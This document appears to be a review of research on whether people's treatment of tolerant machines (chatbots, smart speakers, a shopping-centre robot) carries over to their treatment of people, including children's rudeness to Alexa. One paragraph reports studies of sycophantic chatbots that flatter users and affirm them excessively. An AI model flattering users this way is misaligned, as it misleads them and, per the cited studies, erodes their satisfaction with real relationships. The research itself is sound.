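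Everyone played ten rounds with a computer program, which the researchers described to some people as a bot and to others as a human. The program followed one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, or play tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Everyone then played ten rounds with a new partner, who was nearly always a real person.

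People cooperated less with the real person if they thought they had just been playing a bot. The odds ratio was 0.48 in the first study and 0.74 in the second. If a player would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time (a hypothetical figure), an odds ratio of 0.74 would lower that to about 53%.

The second study is more trustworthy. In the first, the researchers paired people who had received the same treatment, so two players who had both just met a selfish partner could reduce each other's cooperation. People who had played a "bot" were also more likely to doubt that their next partner was human, which would explain some of their selfishness. In the second study, the researchers paired people at random and found no such difference in suspicion, and the effect was smaller but still present. People who expected to play a bot also reported less empathy for it, and those with less empathy cooperated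 less later. Harrell and Traeger suggest that the drop in empathy lasts into the next encounter, though they did not assign empathy at random.

The partner's rule is relevant to tolerance because a bot that always cooperates carries on however often the player cheats it, much as a tolerant assistant carries on after insults. Tit for tat is closer to soft withdrawal, because it stops cooperating after each defection and starts again as soon as the player does. The odds ratios below compare each rule with random play, at the start of the game with the real person. They combine results for supposed bots and supposed humans, because the rules had similar effects for both.

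| First partner's rule | First study (95% interval) | Second study (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.86 (1.24 to 2.66) | 1.60 (1.26 to 1.98) |
| Tit for tat | 3.11 (2.09 to 4.56) | 1.93 (1.51 to 2.38) |

People whose first partner had tolerated everything treated the next person better than did people whose first partner had behaved at random. That counts against the simplest fear about tolerance, that a partner who never retaliates makes people selfish toward everybody. In both studies, people whose first partner had played tit for tat treated the next person better still, as advocates of boundaries would hope. But Harrell and Traeger report no direct test of tit for tat against full tolerance, and the intervals overlap. Random play is also an unpleasant baseline, since many of the moves look like unprovoked cheating.

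They also adjusted these figures for how much each person had cooperated in the first game. This helps separate the effect of the partner's example from that of the player's own character, but it also removes much of the effect that worries critics of tolerant machines, who fear that people get used to cheating a partner who never minds and then do the same to others. People did exploit the tolerant bots. They were less likely to keep cooperating with an always-cooperating "bot" than with a "human" who behaved identically.

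In the second study, the benefits of a cooperative partner were brief. When people moved on to a new person, the benefits had faded by the third round if the earlier partner had always cooperated, and by the fifth if it had played tit for tat. People whose partner had always defected started out as cooperative as those whose partner had played at random, but were clearly less cooperative by the fourth round.

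These bots never spoke, and nobody could insult them. Harrell and Traeger think an AI people can talk to might have different effects. Someone who defects on a bot to earn a larger bonus also has a sensible reason, unlike someone who calls a chatbot worthless for fun.

### Unfair machines and machines that seem to feel

*AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which either an AI or a human gave participants an unfair share of money or work. Participants could then, at some cost to themselves, punish a different person who had been selfish.

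| Experiment | People | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b, a year after it | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3 | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

The gap was almost the same before and after chatbots became popular, so it doesn't seem to depend on their novelty. Zhang and colleagues found that people blame an AI less for being unfair, and that this makes them less eager to punish the next wrongdoer.

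They describe this as a loss of concern for others, because punishing a cheat at one's own expense protects everyone else. But the result fits oddly with the caption experiments. There, people marked Taylor more harshly after dealing with an AI, whereas here they let a selfish stranger off more often after dealing with an unfair one. Both results could be real, but they can't both be symptoms of people simply becoming nastier, and calling both "negative spillover" hides that.

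Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI induced dehumanization*, studied what people think about other people after seeing a machine with apparent feelings. Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, describes an experiment in which 195 people watched the humanoid robot Atlas either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind and were more willing to let a company replace its workers' hot meals with shakes and make the workers wear tracking devices.

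Kim and McGill explain this as a kind of averaging. If a machine seems almost human, people put it in the same mental category as humans, and because they think machines have less of a mind, they come to see humans as slightly less human. Their second experiment, with 451 people, supports this. When the researchers described the robot as having superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision, seeing it dance made people rate humans as more human. In a third experiment, with 651 people, a therapy program that responded to emotions made people see humans as less human, but a highly intelligent program for medical diagnosis did not.

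The other two experiments measured choices. After reading that AI had remarkable emotional abilities, people were more likely to choose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one, even though they had just read about harsh working conditions at Amazon. In the last experiment, 331 people read about a customer-service assistant and could donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of the company's human agents. They were less likely to donate it if the assistant had strong emotional skills.

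This is awkward for designers who favour empathic replies to insults, because a reply that sounds wounded or deeply understanding may calm the user but also make the next human agent seem slightly more like software. The evidence for the second effect is indirect, since Kim and McGill's participants only watched videos or read descriptions. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, a summary from Kim's university, advises companies to stress how AI differs from people and to remind customers when they are dealing with a real person.

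Working with a chatbot may affect generosity as well, though the evidence is patchy. In *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality*, Pisch, Undorf and colleagues (2025) had 158 people solve a difficult language task with either a human or an AI assistant. The participants then played dictator games, in which one player decides how to split some money and the other has no say, and took implicit tests of their attitudes. Working with the AI made only the women less prosocial. If the sexes were evenly split, the comparison is between two groups of about 40 women, and dividing a small sample into subgroups is a common source of effects that don't replicate. Pisch and colleagues attribute the difference to the women's weaker trust that the assistant meant well, which is plausible but needs replication.

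### Using a machine and abusing one

Most of the evidence for carry-over therefore has little to do with abuse.

| Work | What the researchers varied | How they measured treatment of people | Did people mistreat the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernays and colleagues | Tone toward ChatGPT | An email to a subordinate | Yes, in the blame and anger groups |
| Tey and colleagues | Whether the partner seemed to be an AI | Marks for a stranger's caption | No, though they were more demanding |
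| Harrell and Traeger | Whether the partner seemed to be a bot, and its rule | Cooperation in a game | They could cheat it |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether an AI or a human was unfair | Paying to punish a selfish stranger | No, the AI treated them unfairly |
| Kim and McGill | How emotional a machine seemed | Views of workers, a gift card and a donation | No |
| Pisch and colleagues | Whether the partner was a human or an AI | Sharing money | Not part of the task |

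If harshness toward people comes from contact with machines in general, designing an AI to reply more firmly to insults will do nothing about the harshness of users who never insult it. If abuse itself does the damage, the reply could matter a great deal. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, lean toward the first explanation. In two randomised experiments, exposure to AI changed the shared language, attention and cohesion of human teams, whatever the quality of the AI. They conclude that mere exposure probably drives the effect.

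To estimate the effect of abuse alone, researchers need to compare people who abuse a machine with people who use the same machine civilly:

effect of abuse = (treatment of people after abusing a machine) − (treatment of people after using it civilly)

Only Bernays and colleagues come close to measuring this. The civil users in their study are the neutral group, but the difference they report as reliable is with the praise group.

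Warnings that abuse of machines will carry over to people often rest on limited evidence. In Times Higher Education's *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment*, Tae-Shik Gong suggests that if mistreating robots becomes normal, it may affect how customers treat human staff. The worry is reasonable, but Gong studied customers who witnessed a robot being mistreated, and offers the effect on staff only as a possibility.

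### A null result with Siri and Alexa

Burton and Gaskin (2019), in *Thank You, Siri*, asked whether barking orders at voice assistants makes people ruder in general. They surveyed and observed 274 people to measure how polite they were in general and to digital assistants. They found little reason to worry about adults becoming ruder, according to BYU Marriott, the business school at Brigham Young University. Burton and Gaskin had expected the opposite, according to the university's press release, republished by Neuroscience News as *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?*, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for the finding.

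The study makes a large effect of curtness unlikely, but it could easily have missed one as small as the effect on Taylor's marks. Burton and Gaskin do not describe assigning people to be rude or polite, so they were looking for an association. The effect on Taylor's marks, a d of 0.24, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12, and a simple test on 274 people has only about an even chance of detecting a correlation that small.

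Gaskin went further and said that adults needn't say "please" to an assistant. He and Burton thought that the assistants of 2019 didn't seem human enough to affect people's manners, and that a robot with expressive eyes would have had more influence. Current chatbots also lack expressive eyes, but they converse far better than Alexa did then, so the result may not apply to them.

A positive association would not have demonstrated carry-over either. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, cite research by Strait and colleagues in which people who were abusive toward robots were also abusive more often in their tweets generally. Strait and colleagues attributed this to some people being more antisocial than others.

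Lima and Morisseau consider the evidence for carry-over of abuse weak. They mention a study of conversations with an early chatbot called Jabberwacky, in which people were far more abusive than they are with each other but seemed aware that their words did no harm. People need that awareness to keep separate rules for machines. Lima and Morisseau caution, however, that people now often talk to each other through interfaces much like those they use for AI. Someone typing into a chat window has fewer reminders of which rules apply than someone shouting at a smart speaker.

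### How long the effects last

None of the experiments on emails, captions and games tested people again the next day. Taylor's caption came right after the chat with the partner, and Jamie's email came after some filler questions. Tey and colleagues suggest that a "cool down" period between using AI and judging people might help, but they didn't test how long it would need to be.

Effects this brief could matter if they accumulate or recur often. If they accumulate, a year of demanding prompts might leave a person permanently more demanding. If they only recur, someone who switches between a chatbot and colleagues' messages thirty times a day could be in a slightly harsher frame of mind for much of the day, then back to normal by dinner. A short pause before answering a colleague would help with recurring effects but probably wouldn't undo a lasting change.

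The best longer-term experimental evidence concerns flattery. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, a study in *Science* found that advice from a sycophantic chatbot can make people less likely to apologise and more convinced that they are right. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed people for three weeks as part of five studies with 3,075 participants. By the end, users of a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions.

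So the way a chatbot replies can affect how people feel about their social lives over some weeks. But Ibrahim and colleagues studied how readily an AI affirms its users, not how it responds to their insults. And people who become less satisfied with their friends might see them less rather than insult them.

### The precedent of violent video games

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether pretend violence makes people aggressive, and they have far more data on it than on chatbots. *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression over time* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people for between three months and four years. Those who played violent games more were slightly more physically aggressive later, even after allowing for how aggressive they had been at the start. A player one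 standard deviation above average in violent gaming would later be about 0.11 standard deviations more aggressive, or about 0.08 with every available adjustment.

Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson replied in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?* (2020), which analysed 28 samples totalling about 21,000 young people. The correlation between aggressive game play and aggressive behaviour was 0.059. In the studies that followed the most good research practices, it was 0.012, which was not distinguishable from zero. Drummond and colleagues concluded that weak methods and researchers' expectations explain the link better than the games do.

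The two sides differ less over the numbers than over how to interpret them. Treated as simple correlations, 0.08 and 0.059 mean that someone who plays more would be more aggressive than someone who plays less about 53 to 55 times in 100. Prescott and colleagues see a small but real harm, while Drummond and colleagues see an artefact. An effect that small is very hard to distinguish from the influence of an unmeasured factor, such as a chaotic home, and more data of the same kind won't help much.

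In Drummond and colleagues' analysis, studies that covered longer periods found smaller associations between playing violent games and aggression, which is especially relevant to chatbots. If the games gradually made people more aggressive, longer studies should find larger associations. People may learn to keep games and life apart, or any effect may wear off.

*Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* (Kühn et al., 2019) also found no meaningful harm, in an experiment on adults. For two months, participants played the violent game Grand Theft Auto V every day, played the peaceful Sims 3, or played nothing, and they took tests of aggression and empathy before and after. Earlier short laboratory experiments had seemed to show clear effects of violent games, but a 2017 reanalysis by Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder found that selective publication had probably inflated them. Research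 on carry-over from AI also consists mostly of short experiments, so some of its effects may also prove smaller than reported. However, many of these researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes selective reporting harder.

Lima and Morisseau use video games as a parallel when they question whether insults to assistants affect people. They think the fears about violence in games were overdone, but they also cite evidence that sexist content in games influences players' attitudes, so the parallel may not hold for sexual harassment.

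### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to vary whether a machine tolerates abuse and then measure how its users treat people. Separate studies have covered parts of this design. Bernays and colleagues varied the users' tone and measured their emails. Harrell and Traeger varied whether a partner tolerated being cheated. The Alexa trial varied the replies to genuine abuse but followed users only to the end of the conversation.

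Gu and colleagues propose a study close to the missing test. It would compare models trained for maximum deference with models that stay respectful without being subservient, and track how users then behave. Lima and Morisseau call for controlled experiments on how people treat humans and machines, combined with studies that follow the same people over time.

Researchers could build such a test on the tyre-booking experiment, in which a chatbot's absurd offers provoked some users into abusing it, though nobody had asked them to. After the first insult, the software would randomly apologise and continue, object and continue, or pause. A few minutes later, and again after a week, each user would deal with a human agent who made a small mistake, and raters would score the user's messages to the agent.

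It would need to be large. For a standard 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups:

people per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.24 would take about 270 abusive users for each kind of reply. About 18% of the tyre customers became abusive, so at that rate comparing two replies would take about 3,000 people. The difference between two replies to abuse is probably smaller than the difference between an AI and a human partner, and if d were half as large, the experiment would need about 12,000 people.

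If people were kinder to the agent after the chatbot had objected, that would be the first direct evidence that tolerance harms others. If a trial of that size found no difference, that would suggest that how the chatbot responds to abuse doesn't affect how people treat the agent, at least for a week. People might instead be ruder after an objection. Lima and Morisseau warn that people who feel controlled by a machine may push back, and some could take their irritation out on the agent.

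## Studies of children, smart speakers and robots

A machine that accepts any tone of voice might affect children more than adults, because children are still learning how to talk to people. Most adults have already learned not to talk to a colleague the way they talk to a frozen laptop. Parents began to worry about this soon after smart speakers arrived in homes, and the worry has become much more widespread than the evidence supports.

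### Where the worry came from

In a 2016 blog post, the venture capitalist Hunter Walk called the Amazon Echo magical but complained that it was harming a child's manners. According to Eloti Designs' *Amazon Alexa*, Walk doubted that a child understands "why you can boss Alexa around but not a person". His complaint reflected one parent's impression of one family.

In January 2018, the British market-research firm Childwise reported that 42% of British children aged nine to 16 used voice-controlled devices at home, according to The Independent's *Amazon’s Alexa to reward children who behave politely* (2018). VRROOM's *Alexa* puts the firm's 2018 survey at 1,980 children. Childwise's research director, Simon Leggett, said that practically none of the children the firm had talked to ever said "please" or "thank you" to a device, according to the BBC's *Amazon Alexa to reward kids who say*.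 Press accounts give no figure for how the same children spoke to people. Leggett only asked whether the habit would spread: "Will they then start doing the same to shop assistants or teachers?"

Some of the press reported the question as a finding. Computer Weekly's *Alexa makes children rude* said Childwise had found that the way people talk to devices will be reflected in how they talk to each other.

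In a medical journal article, *Effects of smart voice control devices on children*, Arora and Arora (2022) argued that smart speakers can't teach politeness because they expect no "please" and don't react to tone. They thought a smart device couldn't give the feedback that a child usually gets after being rude to a person. BMJ labelled the article as opinion in its press release, *Voice control smart devices may hinder social/ emotional development*, and said that no outside experts had reviewed it. *The Guardian* nevertheless called it "new research" and later corrected the story, according to Full Fact's *Article on impact of voice assistants on children is not ‘new research’* (2022). Anmol Arora told Full Fact that the long-term effects were unknown and could be good or bad.

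In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to an opinion piece on voice-controlled devices and child development*, two psychologists criticised the piece. Amy Orben said it relied largely on news reports and anecdotes. Pete Etchells knew of no evidence that the devices harm empathy or compassion, and mentioned research in which smart speakers, used with adult guidance, helped children understand stories. Their criticism shows that the case for harm was weak, but so little research had been done that harm could not be ruled out.

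Other specialists doubt that manners are the main issue. Jenny Radesky, a developmental and behavioural paediatrician, says in the University of Michigan's *Will Alexa ruin your kids?* that there are bigger questions about how children take in information and build knowledge. In Nautilus' *Don’t Worry If Your Kids Aren’t Polite to Alexa* (2022), the education scholar Jordan Shapiro argues that children can "code switch", talking one way to a device and another to a person.

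Arora and Arora's point about feedback is also out of date. The smart speakers of 2022 could do little when a child was rude, but Guey and colleagues found that some current language models object to an insult and keep helping. Manufacturers now largely decide whether a children's device does this.

### A made-up word for slow talkers

Radesky helped to run the study that comes closest to testing Shapiro's assumption. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021), 22 children aged five to ten chatted with an animated agent on a tablet, while a hidden researcher supplied the agent's side of the conversation. The agent told each child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that the child could say "bungo" to speed it up. Its speech then slowed down about once a minute. Fourteen children used the word the first time this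 happened, and the other eight did so after one to three reminders.

Each child then met a second agent, which also slowed down but never mentioned the word. The researcher then left the room, and the child's parent began to talk slowly, as planned. The researcher came back and asked three interview questions at the same slow pace. Finally, parents tried speaking slowly again at home, usually within a day.

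| Who spoke slowly | Children who said "bungo" | Share | How they usually said it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second agent | 17 of 22 | 77% | Matter-of-factly |
| A parent in the laboratory | 13 of 19 | 68% | Playfully |
| A parent at home | 11 of 20 | 55% | Playfully |
| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 | 18% | Mostly with hesitation |

The second row includes only 19 children because three parents didn't slow down before the researcher returned. With samples this small, the true share could be from about 46% to 85% for parents in the laboratory and from 7% to 39% for the researcher, but the gap between them is probably real.

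So most children did carry a habit from a machine to a person. Sweeney cited a 2021 study as evidence that children don't do this, but if it was this one, Sweeney left out the results with parents. The children did change how they used the habit, though. Eleven of the 13 who said "bungo" to a parent in the laboratory made a joke of it, and several parents reported that it had become a private joke at home. One girl grinned at her mother and said, "You're not a robot, mama!" With the researcher, most children waited politely for the end of each very slow question, though some smirked or glanced at their parent. Of those who had said "bungo" to a parent minutes earlier, only two said it to the researcher.

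This fits the idea that people keep separate rules for separate settings, except that children seem to have one set for parents and another for strangers. Hiniker and colleagues cite earlier research in which even two-year-olds adjusted their speech when speaking to an unfamiliar adult.

The study is weaker evidence about rudeness. "Bungo" is an order, and shouting it while a parent is talking is rather bossy, but it isn't an insult if both of them laugh. The word was also new, so nobody had ever told these children off for using it. They have probably been told many times not to call people stupid, so they have a reason not to say that to people even if they say it to Alexa.

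Bluntness might carry over to conversations with people more easily than "bungo". The agent taught the word explicitly, and the children knew where it came from. A child who gradually stops saying "please" may not notice the change, and if she doesn't, she can't joke about it. The session also lasted less than an hour, whereas a child may give orders to a smart speaker for years.

The result with the researcher somewhat eases Leggett's worry about shop assistants. However, the researcher always came last and was conducting an interview, which may have made the children behave better than usual. The study also can't show whether children would treat a teacher more like a parent or more like a stranger.

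### What children think about being rude to Alexa

Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, gave questionnaires to 166 Scottish children aged eight to 11 and interviewed 28 children, some as young as six.

| Question about smart speakers | Yes | Maybe or sometimes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they have feelings? | 28% | 37% | 35% |
| Can they feel offended? | 23% | 50% | 27% |
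| Is it acceptable to be rude to Alexa? | 9% | 21% | 70% |

Since only 28% were sure that smart speakers have feelings, at least 42% of the children thought rudeness was wrong without being sure that it could hurt the device. In the interviews, one girl explained, "It's not nice to practise being not nice", which is Kant's argument about the old dog. Some children thought it safer to assume that Alexa might have feelings. Others feared that rudeness would make it stop playing their songs or cut off the power.

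The minority of children who accepted rudeness to robots or smart speakers often had different rules for people. A girl of about seven said that a robot doesn't really have feelings, "But humans do, so it's a different side." An older boy said that Alexa might reply in a way that made him feel guilty, but only because someone had programmed it to, so a hurt-sounding reply probably wouldn't restrain him for long.

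Duke University's *'Roomba is like your pet and Alexa is like your friend'* describes a study in which psychologists at Duke and Cornell showed children aged four to 11 videos of Alexa and of Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The children tended to believe that Alexa could think, feel emotions and tell right from wrong, and that Roomba could sense things but had little mental life. Older children credited Alexa with less of a mind, but children of all ages said it was wrong to hit or yell at either device.

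If children object to yelling at a vacuum cleaner that they think has little mental life, they must have some reason besides believing it would be upset. The researchers suggest that some children may have been protecting expensive property. One ten-year-old warned that "the microphone sensors might break if you yell too loudly". Another said that the robot would feel really sad.

Children don't reliably report their own rudeness. None of the Scottish children said on the questionnaire that they were impolite to Alexa, but some said in interviews that they shouted "Shut up!" when it wouldn't stop a song or a timer. Andries and Robertson also describe a German study by Festerling and Siraj, who watched 27 children aged six to ten use voice assistants. Some said "please" and "thank you", but more were unfriendly or aggressive, with remarks such as "you stupid thing". In a 2008 study of Americans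 aged 14 and 15, more than 40% of exchanges with a text-based teaching assistant were inappropriate, and some were sexually explicit.

A raised voice isn't always abuse, though, because a child may only be trying to make a voice assistant hear. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) points out that children often repeat themselves more loudly when an assistant hasn't understood them.

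### A robot in a Japanese shopping centre

The best-documented case of children abusing a machine took place in a shopping complex in Osaka. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes children who persistently blocked a robot's way, insulted it, and sometimes kicked or punched it. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* adds that one child called the robot an idiot eight times and that, a couple of times, somebody hit its head with a bottle.

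At first, when somebody stood in its way, the robot, called Robovie, politely asked them to move, and if they didn't, it turned and went in the other direction. The children often escalated from blocking the robot to hitting it. Its tolerance may have encouraged them, but the researchers had no firmer robot for comparison, and children might have gone just as far with one that told them off.

Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 of the children, aged five to nine, who had seriously abused the robot. Most said they were curious about how it would react or enjoyed abusing it. According to IEEE Spectrum, 74% described the robot as human-like and only 13% as machine-like, and half believed the abuse was stressful or painful for it.

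So believing that a machine can suffer doesn't reliably stop children from abusing it. The belief may still restrain many others, but Nomura and colleagues couldn't tell, because they interviewed only children who had attacked the robot and not those who walked past it.

The same belief could also make abuse more harmful to the child. A child who thinks that a robot feels pain and hits it anyway is practising something much closer to hitting a person than a child who thinks it is a machine. The theory of norm leakage predicts more carry-over when two settings seem alike. The total effect therefore depends on two quantities:

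total carry-over = number of abusive acts × carry-over from each act

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child insults a smart speaker ten times a month if she thinks it feels nothing, and twice a month if she thinks it has feelings. If each insult carries over to her treatment of people five times as strongly in the second case, the total effect is the same. Nobody has measured how either belief changes the number of insults or how strongly they carry over, so it isn't clear whether designers should encourage children to believe that a device has feelings, even just to protect the device. The question matters most for the youngest children, since this belief tends to fade with age.

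### Running towards the grown-ups

In a trial in the shopping centre, Brščić and colleagues reduced the abuse without changing anybody's beliefs. They built a statistical model of when abuse happened, which was mostly when children were in groups with no adults nearby. The robot then estimated its risk of being abused from how long somebody had been interacting with it, how crowded the area was, and whether the people around it were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, it moved towards a busier area or a taller person.

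Shelly, a robot tortoise, hides after a child hits it, whereas Robovie tried to leave before any abuse began. Robovie also brought in adults, who can object, explain and call the parents. But the Robovie trial measured what happened to the robot, and the children it got away from may have learned nothing about how to treat it.

A smart speaker could send a parent a message, since it can't roll towards an adult. Many children would dislike that. Some of the Scottish children confided in the speaker. In the questionnaire, 34% of the children said they would be upset if others at home could hear everything they said to it, and another 22% said they might be.

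Another approach, proposed in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (2024), is for the robot to show clear anger at the first offence. The paper cites research by Yamada and colleagues, who found that abuse is very hard to stop once several children have joined in, and therefore suggested preventing the first child's first act. Anger could work on a child who hasn't thought about what he is doing. But if he is hitting the robot to see how it will react, anger may be what he wants, and a dull response might stop him sooner.

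Curiosity also plays a part in how children treat the latest toys, which use the same kind of language models as adult chatbots. In October 2025 Dangol and colleagues gave eight children aged six to 11 three talking soft toys made by the company Curio. The children were curious and treated the toys as social beings, but the conversations often broke down. The children then began to test and provoke the toys, and their play became increasingly adversarial. Adults respond similarly when chatbots fail them, though they experiment less and are perhaps angrier. The children belonged to a group that regularly helps researchers design technology, so they may have felt freer than most to test the toys' limits.

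Dangol and colleagues note that conflict, pretend aggression and broken toys are an ordinary part of play, through which children learn about rules and control. On this view, a child who calls a talking toy names to see what happens isn't necessarily learning to be cruel. The same child might do it to a teddy bear, but a talking toy answers, so what the child learns may depend on what it says.

In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), 71 children imagined and designed AI toys, and 41 of them said that the toy mustn't use bad words, be mean, bully others or otherwise be rude. These rules were for the toy, however, and children who expect a machine to be polite aren't always polite in return.

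### What parents say they would do

A child who swears at a tolerant smart speaker may still face a consequence if a parent is in the room. For *Parental Responses to Aggressive Child Behavior towards Robots, Smart Speakers, and Tablets* (2022), Naggita, Athiley and colleagues showed 332 American parents a video of a young woman playing an animal-guessing game on a robot, a smart speaker or a tablet. After four wrong guesses, she either gave up quietly or became aggressive, cursing the device, shaking or slamming it, or both. The parents imagined she was their child and rated three statements from 1 to 5.

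| Statement | After quiet behaviour | After aggression | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would be concerned | 3.02 | 4.15 | 0.9 |
| I would take the device away | 1.98 | 3.42 | 1.1 |
| I would reprimand my child | 2.18 | 3.57 | 1.1 |

The effect sizes, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, are large. Parents responded similarly whichever device the woman had attacked, although the researchers had expected them to be most concerned about the robot. When she only swore at the device, 61% of parents said she had mistreated it, compared with 85% when she also shook or slammed it.

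Concerned parents most often mentioned a lack of patience or perseverance (29%), followed by poor emotional control (24%), aggression or rudeness (24%) and bad language (14%). They seem to have seen the outburst mainly as a sign of how the child handles frustration. The child's response to frustration may be a better guide to what needs attention than the state of the smart speaker, which suggests that parents could help by teaching the child what to do when a game goes badly.

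The parents' answers may not match what they would do at home. The "child" was a 20-year-old actress, and it is easier to say in a survey that you would talk calmly with a child than to do it when you are busy. Asked an open question about how they would react to the aggression, only 25% of parents said they would reprimand or correct the child, and 19% said they would use it to teach something.

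The experiment also doesn't show how often children behave like this. Naggita returned to the experiment in a thesis, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), but the evidence there that children verbally abuse smart speakers is still anecdotal. Parents don't hear what a child says to a chatbot when alone in a bedroom, where the chatbot's own reply would matter most.

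### Magic Word and Pretty Please

In 2018, Amazon and Google responded to parents' worries by adding optional politeness features. With Amazon's Magic Word, if a child says "please" when asking about the weather, Alexa gives the forecast and then adds a phrase such as "Thanks for asking so nicely". If the child says "thank you", Alexa answers with something like "You're welcome".

The toymaker Mattel planned to go further with Aristotle, a smart speaker that would have carried out a task only if the child said "please", but the company dropped the product. Amazon told the BBC that child development specialists had advised against such a rule for Alexa.

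Accounts of Google's Pretty Please differ. Nautilus describes it as similar to Amazon's feature, while the University of Michigan says it reminds children to say "please" before the assistant responds. Such a reminder is closer to Mattel's requirement than to praise. Adults who faced a similar requirement in the experiment with Eliza said "please" more often but resented it.

Neither company appears to have published a test of whether its feature makes children more polite, either to the device or to people. The bungo study suggests that an agent can teach a child a word within minutes, and that many children will still use it with a parent the next day. It doesn't show that they would keep saying "please" for months, after the novelty of being thanked has worn off. Even Leggett, who welcomed Magic Word, expected older children to use it less because they know they are talking to a machine.

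Magic Word would presumably thank even a child who says "Play my song, stupid, please". In the Scottish questionnaire, the most popular answer about how Alexa should respond to rudeness was to tell the user to stop (44%), ahead of ignoring it (39%). One girl suggested the reply "Don't use that again because you might hurt someone's feelings", which lets Alexa object on behalf of people without claiming to be hurt.

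A deeper objection is that saying "please" to a device makes the word meaningless. People say it partly to acknowledge that the other person could refuse, and a smart speaker can't. According to Andries and Robertson, the children in Festerling and Siraj's study saw assistants as made to answer every time, but thought a person had the right to stay silent. If saying "please" only earns a recorded compliment, a child could come to treat it as a password. Shapiro instead objects that the devices collect data for commercial gain, and doesn't want children to think they "have to say 'please' to a surveillance system".

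The first objection is weaker than it seems, because most children start by using "please" as a password anyway. Parents ask toddlers for the magic word before giving them a biscuit, long before the children understand that other people have a right to refuse. A smart speaker can help with this early drill, but children still need to deal with people who sometimes do refuse to learn what the word means.
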